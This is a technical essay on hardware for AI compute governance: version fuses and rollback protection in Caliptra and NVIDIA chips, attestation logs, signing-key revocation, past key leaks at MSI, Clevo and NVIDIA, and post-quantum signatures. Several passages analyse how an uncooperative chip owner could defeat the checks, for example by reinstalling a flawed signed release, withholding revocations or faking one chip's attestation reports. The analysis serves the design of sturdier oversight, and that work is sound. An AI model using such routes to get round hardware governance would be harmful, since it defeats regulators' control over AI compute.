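An owner might cut the power while the fuses are burning. This cannot lower the count, and the startup code finishes the burn at the next boot, but only if the chip starts the same release or a newer one. CHIPS Alliance calls this power-fail safe, which is accurate for accidents. However, an owner who interrupted a move from 7 to 10 when the count had reached 8 could presumably reinstall a release numbered 8 or 9.

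A regulator therefore needs evidence that the minimum has risen. Petrie recommends checking this by attestation after every such update, and raising the minimum at the factory before new chips are sold. Caliptra makes the attestation check possible by issuing a certificate at startup that lists both the firmware's number and the number in the fuses.

Another fuse, once burned, permanently disables the whole check. It exists for development devices and for machines where a separate security chip handles rollback. One CHIPS Alliance specification says that manufacturers must never set it on production devices and that the startup code "should" enforce this, but the main one allows the fuse to be burned in the field. An owner who burned it could run any old release without stealing a key. The change would at least show in attestation, because Caliptra includes the fuse's state in its measurements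 and treats the stored minimum as zero once the fuse is burned. A chip designed for governance could leave this fuse out.

The purpose of Caliptra's fuse field for the manifest's maximum version is less clear. The fuse map describes it only as the maximum value for the manifest's security version number. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* adds that the chip's vendor chooses this maximum, up to the size of the fuse field that stores the minimum. The field probably records the highest number that chip can use. If a vendor set it well below the full size, it could also stop a single signed file with a very high number from using up all the remaining fuses, though CHIPS Alliance does not give this as the reason. The field's size is listed as 8 bits in one specification and 4 bytes in the other.

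### How long the fuses last

With one fuse per step, a field of N fuses that signers raise r times a year lasts N/r years:

| Usable steps | Raised quarterly | Raised monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 years | 8 months |
| 32 | 8 years | 2 years 8 months |
| 64 | 16 years | 5 years 4 months |
| 128 | 32 years | 10 years 8 months |

Caliptra has 128 fuses for the minimum version of its own firmware and another 128 for the manifest's. Under the main specification, each counter must be able to reach at least 64, and signers should use it "sparingly". The field for each individual component is much smaller. It has 32 fuses, so it can hold at most 10 steps with three copies of each. The sample configuration gives each component 8 steps, which quarterly changes would use up in two years.

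A chip that has reached its highest possible minimum keeps enforcing it but cannot raise it to block more releases. If signers later found a vulnerability in a release that already carried the highest number, the chip's owner could always reinstall that release. CHIPS Alliance considers exhaustion rare because the number of the running firmware can advance without a change in the minimum. This is of limited help for component firmware, whose running number must also fit within the field.

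These limits are enough for occasional security repairs but far too low for rules that change often. Davidad's emergency updates every ten minutes would use up 128 fuses in 21 hours and 20 minutes if each one raised the minimum firmware version. Some license designs would also use spare fuses to record which licenses a chip has used, leaving fewer for versions.

NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules are small computers for robots and other embedded AI. According to NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, their processor has too few fuses to give every piece of startup software its own counter. Instead, one counter with 128 steps protects a signed configuration file that lists the minimum versions for all the later pieces. In NVIDIA's demonstration, an engineer sets a bootloader's version to 3, then installs a copy marked 1. The device reports that it expected version 3 and stops.

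A governance chip could use the same arrangement to protect many rules with one counter. But every new list of minimums needs a higher number than the last, or the owner could restore the previous list. The arrangement therefore saves fuses when there are many rules. It saves none for a single rule that changes often, unless signers combine several changes into one update.

### What NVIDIA documents

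NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have rollback protection, but few details are public. The product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, attributes rollback protection and key revocation to the external security chip on the board. Petrie infers that the H100 must have secure memory to store a minimum firmware version. He could not determine how much of that memory was free, or whether the attestation report included the minimum version.

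The GPU can provide some of this protection without the external chip, as a customer notice about the previous generation shows. During a severe shortage of that chip, NVIDIA began selling versions of the A100 and several other GPUs without it. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* says that these boards keep secure boot and rollback protection but lose firmware attestation and key revocation. They can still refuse old firmware but cannot prove to a distant regulator which firmware they are running. Two A100 boards of the same model may differ in these protections, and only the part number distinguishes them.

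NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, for customers using confidential computing on Hopper, the H100's generation, returning from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This could mean that a fuse blocks the older release or only that NVIDIA will not help if something goes wrong. Compatibility may be part of the reason, since NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give 1.8.0 as the minimum for one confidential computing mode on the H100 and H200. The "not supported" statement is therefore weak evidence that the hardware enforces 1.8.0 as a minimum.

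Other parts of NVIDIA's systems provide better evidence of what a regulator could check. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists 64 measurements that an external root of trust can report about itself and the component it protects. They include hashes of the rollback fuses and the key revocation fuses, and the security version numbers of both stored copies of the component's firmware. NVIDIA publishes reference values for these, so a verifier can learn which firmware is installed and whether the fuses match the expected state. The fuse state matters because a part running the newest release might still accept an older one. However, the list is for a switch tray, the unit that connects GPUs in a large system. It covers programmable logic chips, management controllers, network switches and ordinary processors, but not the GPU.

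The fullest description of an NVIDIA counter is for Tegra, a family of chips NVIDIA sells for cars. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* explains that the minimum version for NVIDIA's own firmware on these chips is the sum of two numbers. NVIDIA burns one into the chip on its production line, and no software can change it. The company that builds the chip into its product can raise the other after sale. If the factory number is 3 and the field number is 2, the chip refuses any version below 5.

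The two numbers also use different encodings. For the first stage of startup software, seven fuses hold the factory number in ordinary binary, from 0 to 127, which works because NVIDIA programs an absolute value. The field number has 32 fuses and counts from 0 to 32, one fuse at a time. A governance chip could similarly have two numbers, one that the manufacturer can raise and one that a regulator can raise, with neither able to cancel the other's.

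Some of Tegra's protections would be too weak against a hostile owner. Only software checks the field number, and raising it requires a separate opt-in fuse. Some firmware also checks its own version after it starts, and NVIDIA lists the check by the software that loads it as "to be determined". An old release would then have to stop itself from running, which is a poor defense if it was banned because its code is faulty. None of this shows how the H100 works. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the signature checks on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but doesn't mention a version counter.

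### When the newest release is the faulty one

NVIDIA accidentally lifted its own limit on cryptocurrency mining for some graphics cards. In February 2021 the company released the GeForce RTX 3060, a card for gamers, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. NVIDIA said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. In March it published a test driver, version 470.05, containing internal development code that lifted the limit on some cards. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it, and it carried a valid signature.

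A version counter would not have stopped this. The faulty driver was newer than earlier ones, so it would have met any minimum then in force. NVIDIA could have published a corrected driver that raised the minimum, but the minimum rises only on cards that run the corrected driver, and miners had good reason not to install it. Cards that shipped from about the middle of May 2021 needed a newer driver with a reworked limiter. NVIDIA could require this driver because it had not yet sold those cards, but cards already sold could keep using the faulty one.

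Petrie thinks a license check would be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because it does not have to recognize what kind of work the chip is doing. That simplicity makes bugs less likely, but it would not prevent a company from signing and publishing the wrong file, as happened in 2021.

The same problem affects chips that have never run the faulty release. Suppose release 5 is sound, release 6 has a hole that disables the license check, and release 7 repairs it and raises the minimum to 7. A chip that has installed release 7 will reject release 6, but a chip still on release 5 has a minimum of 5, so its owner can install release 6 instead of release 7. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a vulnerable release indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out. The more chips an owner keeps on old firmware, the more chips each future flaw could free from the license check.

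A minimum also cannot exclude just one release from the middle of the sequence. To ban release 6, the signers have to ban release 5 as well, even though nothing is wrong with it. Separate counters for separate pieces of firmware limit the disruption. Intel's Agilex 7 programmable chips have four such counters, each with values from 0 to 63, so that a user can withdraw one signed file without canceling the key that signed it (Intel, 2023). Everything signed with that key under the other three counters stays valid.

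The best time to catch a faulty release is before anyone signs it. If several approvers test each release independently, an error will be published only if everyone whose signature is needed misses it. After publication, the signers depend on owners to install the repair, or on some penalty for those who don't.

### When the minimum is too high

Raising the minimum version too early can be as harmful as raising it too late. If release 12 raises the minimum to 12 and then turns out to stop licensed chips from working, their owners cannot go back to release 11, because nobody can restore a burned fuse. On Caliptra, the minimum also stays in force when a chip changes owners.

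Fixing the chips requires a new release numbered 12 or higher. It can contain the old code from release 11 with a new number, so engineers may be able to prepare it within hours. But the signature covers the number, so the file needs new signatures. In a scheme that required four of five governments to sign, any two could leave the chips broken by withholding their signatures, even though the owners had done nothing wrong.

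If someone mistyped a release number as 128 instead of 12 and signed the release, a chip with 128 fuses and no lower maximum would burn all of them. For the rest of its life, the chip would accept only releases numbered 128 and could not tell old ones from new ones. Software that prepares files for signing should therefore reject any jump of more than one step, and the chip should have its own limit as well.

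NVIDIA's Tegra design includes precautions against such accidents. The chip keeps two copies of its startup software and raises the minimum only to the lower of their two version numbers. If one copy is version 12 and the other is version 11, the minimum stays at 11, and the older copy can still start the chip if the newer one fails. The software checks the supply voltages and the temperature before it burns a fuse, and waits until the next boot if either is unsuitable. When a further security fuse is set, the software also locks the fuses before the operating system starts, to prevent what NVIDIA calls "malicious over-ratcheting".

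These precautions all delay the rise in the minimum, which gives a hostile owner more time to return to older firmware. On a chip that copied Tegra's rule, an owner could prevent the minimum from rising by keeping the old release in the second slot. A regulator could set a deadline, giving owners, say, 30 days to report problems with a new release before attestation would have to show the higher minimum.

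### Updates without a restart

Restarting a chip in the middle of a training run is expensive, which gives even cooperative owners a reason to put off updates. Caliptra can replace its own running firmware without restarting the chip or the machine, which CHIPS Alliance calls a hitless update. The read-only code checks the new firmware's signatures and version number as it would at startup, and the new firmware takes effect immediately. The operator also has to write the new firmware to permanent storage, or the next restart will load the old version.

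The update fails if it changes the first stage of replaceable code, the owner's keys or the choice of manufacturer's key, so those changes still need a restart. The feature covers only Caliptra's firmware, so a GPU that contained Caliptra would need a separate way to replace the firmware on its control processor without interrupting a workload.

Skipping the restart creates a problem for attestation, because the new firmware inherits some of the old firmware's memory. CHIPS Alliance gives an example with three versions, where A and C are presumed good and B is known to be bad. One chip starts with A, updates to B and then to C. Another goes straight from A to C. If each chip reports only its starting and current versions, both report A and C, and a verifier cannot tell which chip ran B.

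Caliptra therefore keeps two kinds of measurement. The current one is a hash of the firmware now running. The cumulative one is a single hash that depends on every version since the chip was switched on. At each update, the chip joins the old cumulative value to the hash of the new firmware and hashes the result:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(new firmware))

If *s* is the starting value and *a*, *b* and *c* are the hashes of the three versions, the chip that skipped B ends with H(H(*s* ‖ *a*) ‖ *c*), where ‖ joins two strings in order. The chip that ran B ends with an unrelated value, H(H(H(*s* ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*).

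To find out whether a chip has run B, a verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It sends the chip a random number, which the chip must include in its signed reply. An old reply therefore cannot pass as a new one.
2. It checks the chip's certificates, and confirms that the firmware now running is A or C. If B is running, the verifier rejects the report.
3. It reads a log of the versions the chip has run, and repeats the hashing from the starting value.
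4. If the result matches the cumulative value in the signed reply, the log is complete and in the right order. The verifier then looks for B in it.

The log needs no protection and the owner can store it anywhere, because deleting B from it would make the calculation in step 3 give the wrong result. B also cannot remove its own hash from the cumulative value, because an earlier stage of firmware adds the hash before B starts, and the hardware register that holds the value can only be extended. B could, however, have altered measurements of other components that Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory, so a verifier that finds B in the log should distrust those measurements until the chip has fully restarted.

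Other components on the chip may reset by themselves, which complicates their logs. Caliptra counts each component's resets and updates together. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a component starts with firmware A, resets once, updates to B, and resets twice more. The log contains only the start at count 0 and the update at count 2, and the chip reports a final count of 4. The verifier can infer the sequence A, A, B, B, B and compute the matching hash.

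The cumulative record does not survive a loss of power. An owner could run B for a weekend, switch the chip off, start it with C on Monday and present a log that contains only C. The version fuses would prevent this if the minimum had already risen above B's number, but not if B had the same number as C. To detect the switch, a regulator would need reports frequent enough to show the gap, or a permanent restart count that the owner could not reset.

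## Revoking a compromised signing key

Rollback protection works only while the signing key is safe. A thief who has copied the key can sign malicious firmware and give it any security version number, so the file passes a check that only rejects low numbers. To stop the thief, chips have to revoke the key, meaning they no longer accept any signature made with it. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a set of requirements from the Open Compute Project (an industry group for data-center hardware), tells designers to keep the fuses that revoke keys separate from the fuses that count versions.

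Revoking a key also blocks the genuine files signed with it. A signature doesn't prove when it was made, so a chip cannot distinguish a release that the manufacturer signed last year from one that a thief signed this morning. The manufacturer therefore has to sign its current firmware again with another key before it revokes the old one. Planned replacement of a key that nobody has stolen is easier, because the old signatures remain trustworthy and chips can accept both keys during the changeover.

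### What a thief could do with each key

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | Chips at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Replace the governance code, including its license and location checks | Every chip that trusts the key |
| License-signing key | Issue licenses that the regulator has refused | Every chip that checks licenses against the matching public key |
| One chip's attestation key | Sign false reports in that chip's name | One |
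| Factory key that certifies attestation keys | Create identities for chips that the manufacturer never made | No fixed limit |

A thief can do less damage with a stolen license-signing key than with a stolen firmware-signing key. The license key can't be used to change the firmware, so the chips still enforce any other limits and report accurately. The thief also couldn't use it to shut chips down, since the regulator could keep issuing its own licenses.

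An owner who had one chip's attestation key could move that chip to a forbidden country while another computer kept sending reassuring reports from the original site. The harm is limited to one chip unless the attacker can cheaply extract keys from others. The factory key should have much stronger protection, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends keeping it in a hardware security module on an isolated manufacturing network.

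### Spare keys and revocation fuses

A manufacturer can prepare for the theft of a signing key by building several trusted keys into each chip, with a way to cancel them one at a time. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes this method for devices without network access. The manufacturer generates all the keys in advance, signs with one and holds the others in reserve.

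Public keys can take up a lot of space. Microchip gives 2,592 bytes for one newer type, ML-DSA-87, against 133 bytes for an elliptic-curve key, so designers often store a hash of each key instead. Caliptra needs even less room, because its fuses hold one 384-bit hash that covers the full lists of key hashes. Each firmware file carries the lists, the public key in use and that key's position in its list, called the index. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the read-only startup code checks the key as follows:

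1. It checks the lists in the file against the hash in the fuses.
2. It hashes the public key in the file and compares the result with the list entry at the given index.
3. It reads the revocation fuse for that index and rejects the file if the fuse is burned.
4. It uses the key to verify the manufacturer's signature.

Every file needs two signatures from the manufacturer, and the startup code checks both keys in this way. One signature uses elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), and the other uses LMS or ML-DSA, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. A thief therefore needs both private keys, which are harder to steal if the manufacturer stores them in different places.

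Caliptra has slots for 4 ECC keys, 4 ML-DSA keys and 32 LMS keys, with a revocation fuse for each. It probably has more LMS slots because an LMS key can safely make only a limited number of signatures, 32,768 in Caliptra's configuration. CHIPS Alliance notes that storing each LMS revocation bit redundantly would leave 16 or fewer usable LMS keys, unless the hardware supplies the redundancy itself. It also recommends creating the LMS keys in security modules at several distant sites.

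Because every file needs an ECC signature, a chip can recover from the theft of only three ECC keys, however many LMS keys remain. The reference fuse map for Caliptra Subsystem, a larger design built around Caliptra, has room for 16 key-list hashes, each with its own revocation fuses, which in principle allows 64 ECC keys. But the factory has to burn in all 16 hashes, so every key has to exist before the chip is sold.

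Reserve keys need at least as much protection as the key in use, because chips already accept firmware signed with them. NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation* states that Jetson Orin modules accept firmware signed with any of three keys until someone revokes that key. If a manufacturer kept all its reserve keys in one vault, a single burglary could compromise them all.

### Burning the fuse

Attackers can misuse revocation. Microchip's *Revocation Table* warns that an unauthorized change could invalidate good keys and leave a device unable to boot. CHIPS Alliance requires chip designers to control who can burn fuses after sale, but lets them choose the method. Its *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* gives some options, such as having the chip accept commands only from a trusted component, or requiring a signature or a code computed with a shared secret key.

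Requiring a signature on revocation commands looks best for governance. The owner might control the trusted component, and a shared secret would have to be stored in hardware that the owner can open, whereas checking a signature requires only a public key. The command that locks a group of fuses should also require a signature, because nobody can write to the fuses once they are locked. An owner who could lock the revocation fuses could prevent every remaining key from being revoked.

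Caliptra protects its revocation fuses less strictly than its version fuses. Only read-only startup code can burn the version fuses, but CHIPS Alliance allows replaceable firmware on the chip's control unit to burn the revocation fuses. A thief who could sign firmware for that unit could replace the code that is supposed to carry out the revocation.

Designers also have to decide whether anyone can revoke the last key. Kelly's requirements forbid this, so the last key stays valid permanently. NVIDIA's Jetson modules also make the last key irrevocable, with 16 keys on Thor and 3 on Orin. Caliptra's startup code rejects any key whose fuse is burned, including the last, so burning all four ECC fuses would presumably leave a chip unable to start any firmware.

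An irrevocable last key prevents a mistake from destroying a robot company's products, but it also lets a thief who gets that key control regulated chips for the rest of their lives. A regulator might prefer a chip that stops working once its last key is revoked, but then anyone who can burn the fuses can also destroy the whole fleet.

Caliptra cannot switch to a reserve key in a live update. At a full start, the startup code saves the key's index in memory that later code cannot change. During a live update, it compares the new file's index with the saved one and keeps the old firmware if they differ. CHIPS Alliance says this ensures that the key is the one used at the full start. A restart is also needed to update the certificate for the first stage of firmware, which covers the index and is created only at a full start. After a live change of key, the chip would still present a certificate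 based on the old index. An emergency revocation would therefore interrupt every training run on the affected chips.

A regulator would then want proof that the fuse is burned. Caliptra's startup measurements include the index of the key in use, but CHIPS Alliance does not list the revocation fuses among them. A verifier could see that a chip had started with key 1, but not whether it would still accept key 0. A governance chip should report these fuses too, as some of NVIDIA's external security chips already do.

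### Certificate status lists

Revoking an attestation key is easier because a remote verifier checks its signatures. The manufacturer issues a certificate for each chip's key. If the key leaks, the manufacturer adds the certificate to a certificate revocation list, a signed list that verifiers download and check before trusting a report. The chip's owner doesn't have to cooperate and cannot prevent the revocation.

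The chip permanently loses its factory identity, because CHIPS Alliance makes the certificate for that identity non-renewable. The owner can burn extra random bits into a Caliptra chip to give it a new secondary identity, but someone would have to certify that identity separately. A regulator would probably want to watch this process, since it could no longer rely on the factory key to show that the new key came from the chip.

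Status lists work poorly for firmware-signing keys because the chip itself would have to check the list, and a chip on an isolated network cannot download one. If chips kept working without a recent list, an owner could defeat revocation by blocking the download. If they stopped working, isolated chips would stop even when their owners had done nothing wrong. An owner could also give the chip an old list, which would have a valid signature but lack the newest entry.

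### The ordering problem

To be protected, a chip has to learn that a key is bad before it accepts anything the thief has signed. On a governed chip there is no guarantee that this will happen, for the following reasons:

1. A chip cannot detect the theft of a key, so it has to learn of it from a message.
2. The message needs a signature, or anyone could revoke good keys and disable chips.
3. The thief can sign messages too. Unless revocation requires something the thief lacks, the thief can send false revocations, or firmware that ignores real ones, and the outcome depends on which message arrives first.
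4. The owner controls what arrives. An owner who wants to escape the rules can use firmware signed with the stolen key, and so gains by never delivering the revocation.

Kelly's requirements depend on the owner's cooperation, because the device revokes a key only after starting from a signed firmware image that contains the instruction to do so. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor will not revoke a key that either copy of its startup software still uses. An uncooperative owner could therefore block the revocation by never updating the second copy, as with Tegra's version counter.

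Thor also has a partial defense against false revocations. When a policy fuse is set, Thor revokes only keys numbered lower than the one in use. A thief with key 3 could revoke keys 0 to 2 but not key 4, which the rightful signer could then use to revoke key 3. However, the startup software that carries out the revocation is replaceable, so a thief's version might ignore the rule.

#### A separate revocation key

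Requiring a different key for revocation protects better against a thief. Kelly recommends a layered system like the carmakers', in which the offline root key signs only a manifest, a list of the keys that may sign firmware. If someone steals a firmware-signing key, the holder of the root key signs a new manifest without it, and the thief cannot sign a competing one. Each manifest is numbered, and the chip burns a fuse when the number goes up by one, so the chip's owner cannot later restore the old manifest.

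A regulator could also hold a key that can revoke other keys but cannot approve anything. Someone who stole this key couldn't loosen any rules, but could disable chips by revoking all their good keys, unless the last key was irrevocable. Neither version helps with an uncooperative owner, who can withhold the manifest from the chip.

#### Several approvers

If updates need k of n approvers to sign and k is at least 2, a thief with one stolen key cannot sign anything alone. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the remaining approvers can remove the stolen key without racing the thief. If they don't replace it, the rule becomes 3 of 4, and two approvers can block an update instead of three. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the message that removes the stolen key must also add its replacement, because the four remaining keys could not produce the five signatures needed to add it later.

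A chip that misses the revocation is also safer than it would be with one signer, since with a 3-of-5 threshold the thief still needs two more keys. But stolen keys accumulate on such a chip. Suppose thieves steal one approver's key in 2028, another's in 2030 and a third's in 2032, and the approvers replace each key promptly. A chip that has installed every update never trusts more than one stolen key at a time, but a chip still using the 2027 list would accept firmware signed with all three.

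#### Refusing new licenses

Operating licenses could give an uncooperative owner a reason to deliver the revocation, which neither of these measures does. The regulator would ask each chip for an attestation report that includes the state of its revocation fuses, and would issue no new license until the stolen key's fuse was burned. If licenses lasted about a week, as in Petrie's example, a chip in constant use would stop about a week after its last renewal.

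This works only if the stolen key cannot be used to remove the license check. Once an owner has installed firmware without the check, the chip needs no more licenses and the owner has no reason to send a report. Refusing licenses would therefore pressure only owners who had not yet obtained the thief's firmware. Petrie's proposal to put license checks in fixed circuits would solve this problem, because firmware could not remove them. It would not help if the thief stole the license-signing key, since the thief could then issue licenses.

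A workable design would use both an offline root key or a group of approvers to keep the thief from interfering with the revocation, and expiring licenses checked by fixed circuits to make the owner install it. Some of the burden would fall on honest owners who couldn't restart or report in time.

### Three leaks from the computer industry

No governance firmware is in service, so no theft of its signing keys has been recorded. The closest cases involve ordinary computers, whose owners mostly had good reason to want the stolen keys revoked.

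#### MSI, 2023

Intel Boot Guard checks the first firmware that a PC runs. The chipset's fuses hold a hash of the PC maker's root public key. The root key signs a manifest that identifies a second key, and the second key signs a description of the permitted startup code.

Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* dates the attack on MSI, a Taiwanese PC maker, to March 2023. A ransomware group called Money Message took 1.5 terabytes of data, and by early May the files were circulating online. Binarly (2025), a company that sells tools for finding firmware flaws, counted four Boot Guard private keys affecting 116 MSI devices and 27 firmware-image keys affecting 57 products. The files also contained an Intel platform key that affected 14 devices from various manufacturers. (Binarly's 2023 analysis gave 166 devices for the Boot Guard keys, probably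 a slip, as Dark Reading also reported 116.)

Boot Guard's layers resemble the arrangement Kelly recommends, and they might have helped if the lower key alone had leaked. But Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reported that the leaked material included the private keys for both layers, so the keys had not been stored separately.

MSI could not revoke the root key on machines it had already sold. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, explain that devices remain vulnerable years later because nobody can change the key's hash, which is fused into the hardware. Firmware updates can replace keys kept in rewritable memory, but not this root key. In 2023, Binarly searched the firmware on MSI's website and found no malicious code from the breach.

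It is also unclear who created such keys. On May 8, 2023, Intel said that the PC maker generates them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs* (2023). But Binarly had found a key from a 2022 Lenovo leak on both Intel and Supermicro devices, and suggested that Intel might be generating keys for its customers. If so, one leak can expose the products of companies that did nothing wrong and may not know they share a key.

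#### Clevo, 2025

Clevo, which makes laptops and firmware for other brands, accidentally included its unencrypted private keys for both layers of Boot Guard in a public firmware update package. The researcher Thierry Laurion alerted Binarly in March 2025. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 15 firmware images that rely on the leaked keys, the newest dated February 4, 2025. Eleven were the latest version for their device, so keeping those devices up to date did not protect them. The list has 12 images from Gigabyte, one from XPG and two without a brand name, although Binarly elsewhere describes all 15 as Gigabyte firmware.

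The response was slow. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), the center notified Intel and the firmware supplier Insyde on March 26 but did not notify Clevo until June 24. The center published its warning on October 13. By then Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package but announced no public remedy. Withdrawing the package stops new downloads but doesn't remove copies people already have.

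Matrosov and Pagani describe another case in which recovery went better. Manufacturers had shipped PCs with test versions of the Platform Key, which controls a later stage of startup. Binarly examined 80,000 firmware images and found a non-production key in 10 percent of them. One of the private keys was public on GitHub for about six months in 2023. Binarly publicized the problem in 2024 and found almost no vulnerable firmware in 2025. Because this key is in rewritable storage, manufacturers could fix new firmware, but owners of older machines still have to install the fix.

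#### NVIDIA, 2022

The hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA in February 2022. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reported that the group demanded an end to the mining limits on the company's RTX 30 graphics cards, which NVIDIA had accidentally lifted on some cards a year earlier. When NVIDIA did not comply, the group published stolen files that included two code-signing certificates and the means to sign with them. NVIDIA had used the certificates to sign Windows drivers and programs. A GPU checks the signature on its own firmware separately.

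Both stolen Nvidia certificates had already expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* dates the first malware signed with them to one day after the leak. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explained that Windows accepted expired certificates for drivers if the certificates dated from before July 29, 2015. Microsoft had made this exception to keep old devices working. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* found that all the malware seen by then used the certificate that had expired in 2014.

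NVIDIA could not revoke the certificates itself, because only the authority that issues a certificate can do that. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* later described the certificate as revoked and said that Windows reports an error for drivers signed with a revoked certificate. But *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* reported that the Windows check on drivers did not enforce revocation or expiry. The version of Windows may explain the difference. Newer installations of Windows 10 with secure boot required a stricter kind of certificate than either of the stolen ones, while older systems could still load the malicious drivers. Administrators could also block the stolen certificates.

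The expiry dates should have made this theft almost harmless, but Microsoft had not enforced them, to preserve compatibility. To enforce expiry dates, an AI chip would also need a clock that its owner could not set back.

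## Replacing root keys and signature algorithms on schedule

Revoking a stolen key works because the other keys are still secret. They would stop being secret if someone found a fast way to compute private keys from public ones. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor that product can compute the private key. Elliptic-curve keys rely instead on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. A fast method for solving either problem would break every key that relies on it, and the attacker wouldn't need to steal anything because every firmware file includes the public key.

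Burning the revocation fuse would then achieve little, since the attacker could break the replacement key in the same way. It might gain some time on a chip like Caliptra, whose firmware files list only hashes of the reserve keys, because an attacker cannot start work on a reserve key until the manufacturer reveals it by signing a release. Four keys would last about two years if each took six months of computing to break and every chip received each revocation in time, but only about four hours if each took an hour.

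The same discovery would let an attacker forge any attestation reports and operating licenses that used the broken signature algorithm. A regulator could then no longer rely on a chip's attestation report to learn which firmware it was running.

### Why read-only code sets the limit

If a chip's read-only startup code can verify only RSA signatures, the manufacturer could still update the later firmware stages to check a newer kind of signature. But the startup code would accept any first stage with a valid RSA signature, so someone who could forge one could write a first stage that leaves out the new checks. Nobody could then rely on the chip to enforce governance rules, although it would still run AI workloads as well as before.

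The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) that firmware-signing algorithms are often locked in for the life of a system. The NSA (2026) added on December 2, 2026, that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protections could lead to costly hardware replacement. That warning is for owners who want to be secure, but an owner who dislikes the governance rules would have good reason to keep the vulnerable chips, and their resale value might even rise.

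Petrie's proposal to put the license-checking key in mask ROM has the same weakness, because the circuits fix the algorithm as well as the key.

The usual remedy is cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms without much disruption. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House budget office memo, Vought (2026) tells federal agencies to name the algorithm in a configuration file so that administrators can change it without new software. On a governed chip, the administrator works for the owner, who could use such a file to select a broken algorithm. The file would therefore have to be signed, and the startup code would already have to contain the replacement algorithm.

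### The signatures available

These are the main candidates, with sizes in bytes. The elliptic-curve, LMS and ML-DSA figures are for the versions in Caliptra.

| Signature type | Hard problem behind it | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072-bit | Factoring | 384 | 384 |
| Elliptic-curve, P-384 | Discrete logarithm | 96 | 96 |
| LMS | Reversing a hash function | 48 | 1,620 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Problems on high-dimensional lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 |

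Most secure boot systems in service use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which are compact. A large enough quantum computer would break both. Vought writes that no such machine is yet known to exist but that one may arrive in the coming decade. The NSA rejects longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a solution. Post-quantum algorithms, such as LMS and ML-DSA, run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve quickly.

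#### How LMS works

LMS (Leighton-Micali Signature) relies only on a hash function. Its private key consists of many one-time keys, each of which may sign a single file. With Caliptra's settings, a one-time key works like this:

1. The signer picks 51 secret random values and hashes each one 15 times in a row, which produces 51 chains. A hash of all the chain ends is the one-time public key.
2. To sign a file, the signer hashes it into 48 digits, each from 0 to 15, and adds three checksum digits.
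3. For each digit *d*, the signer publishes the value that is *d* steps along the matching chain.
4. The chip hashes each published value another 15 − *d* times, then checks that the chain ends give the right public key.

Anyone can move along a chain, but only forward, so a forger can change a 4 to a 9 but can't lower a digit. Raising the other digits lowers the checksum, so any forgery would require moving backward on at least one chain.

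This protection fails if the signer uses a one-time key twice. If a chain's digit was 9 for one file and 4 for the other, a forger can produce every value from 4 upward. The forger needs a malicious file whose 51 digits are each at least as high as the lower of the two published digits for that chain. By a rough calculation, finding one would take billions or trillions of tries, which a modern GPU could finish in minutes or hours.

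Caliptra's version has 32,768 one-time keys, arranged as the leaves of a tree. The signer hashes neighboring leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains after 15 rounds (2¹⁵ = 32,768). The chip needs only this top hash to check any signature. Each signature includes the 15 neighboring hashes on the path from its leaf to the top, at 24 bytes each.

The signer must keep a permanent record of which one-time keys it has used, and backups make this difficult. If a security module fails after 400 signatures and its operator restores a copy made after 300, the module's next 100 signatures will reuse keys. The NSA therefore wants hardware to do both the signing and the record-keeping, with backup procedures that prevent reuse. A manufacturer could also give each site its own LMS key, since Caliptra has slots for 32.

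An LMS key's 32,768 signatures are enough for firmware. Daily releases would take almost 90 years to use them up, although Davidad's emergency changes every ten minutes would exhaust them in less than eight months. Operating licenses need far more signatures. A regulator that signed a separate license each week for 100,000 chips would use up one LMS key in the first week and all 32 in under 11 weeks.

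ML-DSA has no such limit, and the NSA considers it a reasonable choice when a signer needs more signatures than one LMS key can provide. SLH-DSA, another hash-based scheme, also needs no record of used keys, but its signatures are larger and take longer to make. Vought lists it as a robust fallback for civilian agencies, but the NSA does not approve it for any use in national security systems.

### Requiring two signatures

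Caliptra's pairing of an elliptic-curve signature with a post-quantum one also helps if one of the algorithms is broken. The chip requires both signatures, so a forger who has stolen no keys must break both algorithms. If the chip accepted either signature alone, the forger would only need to break the weaker algorithm.

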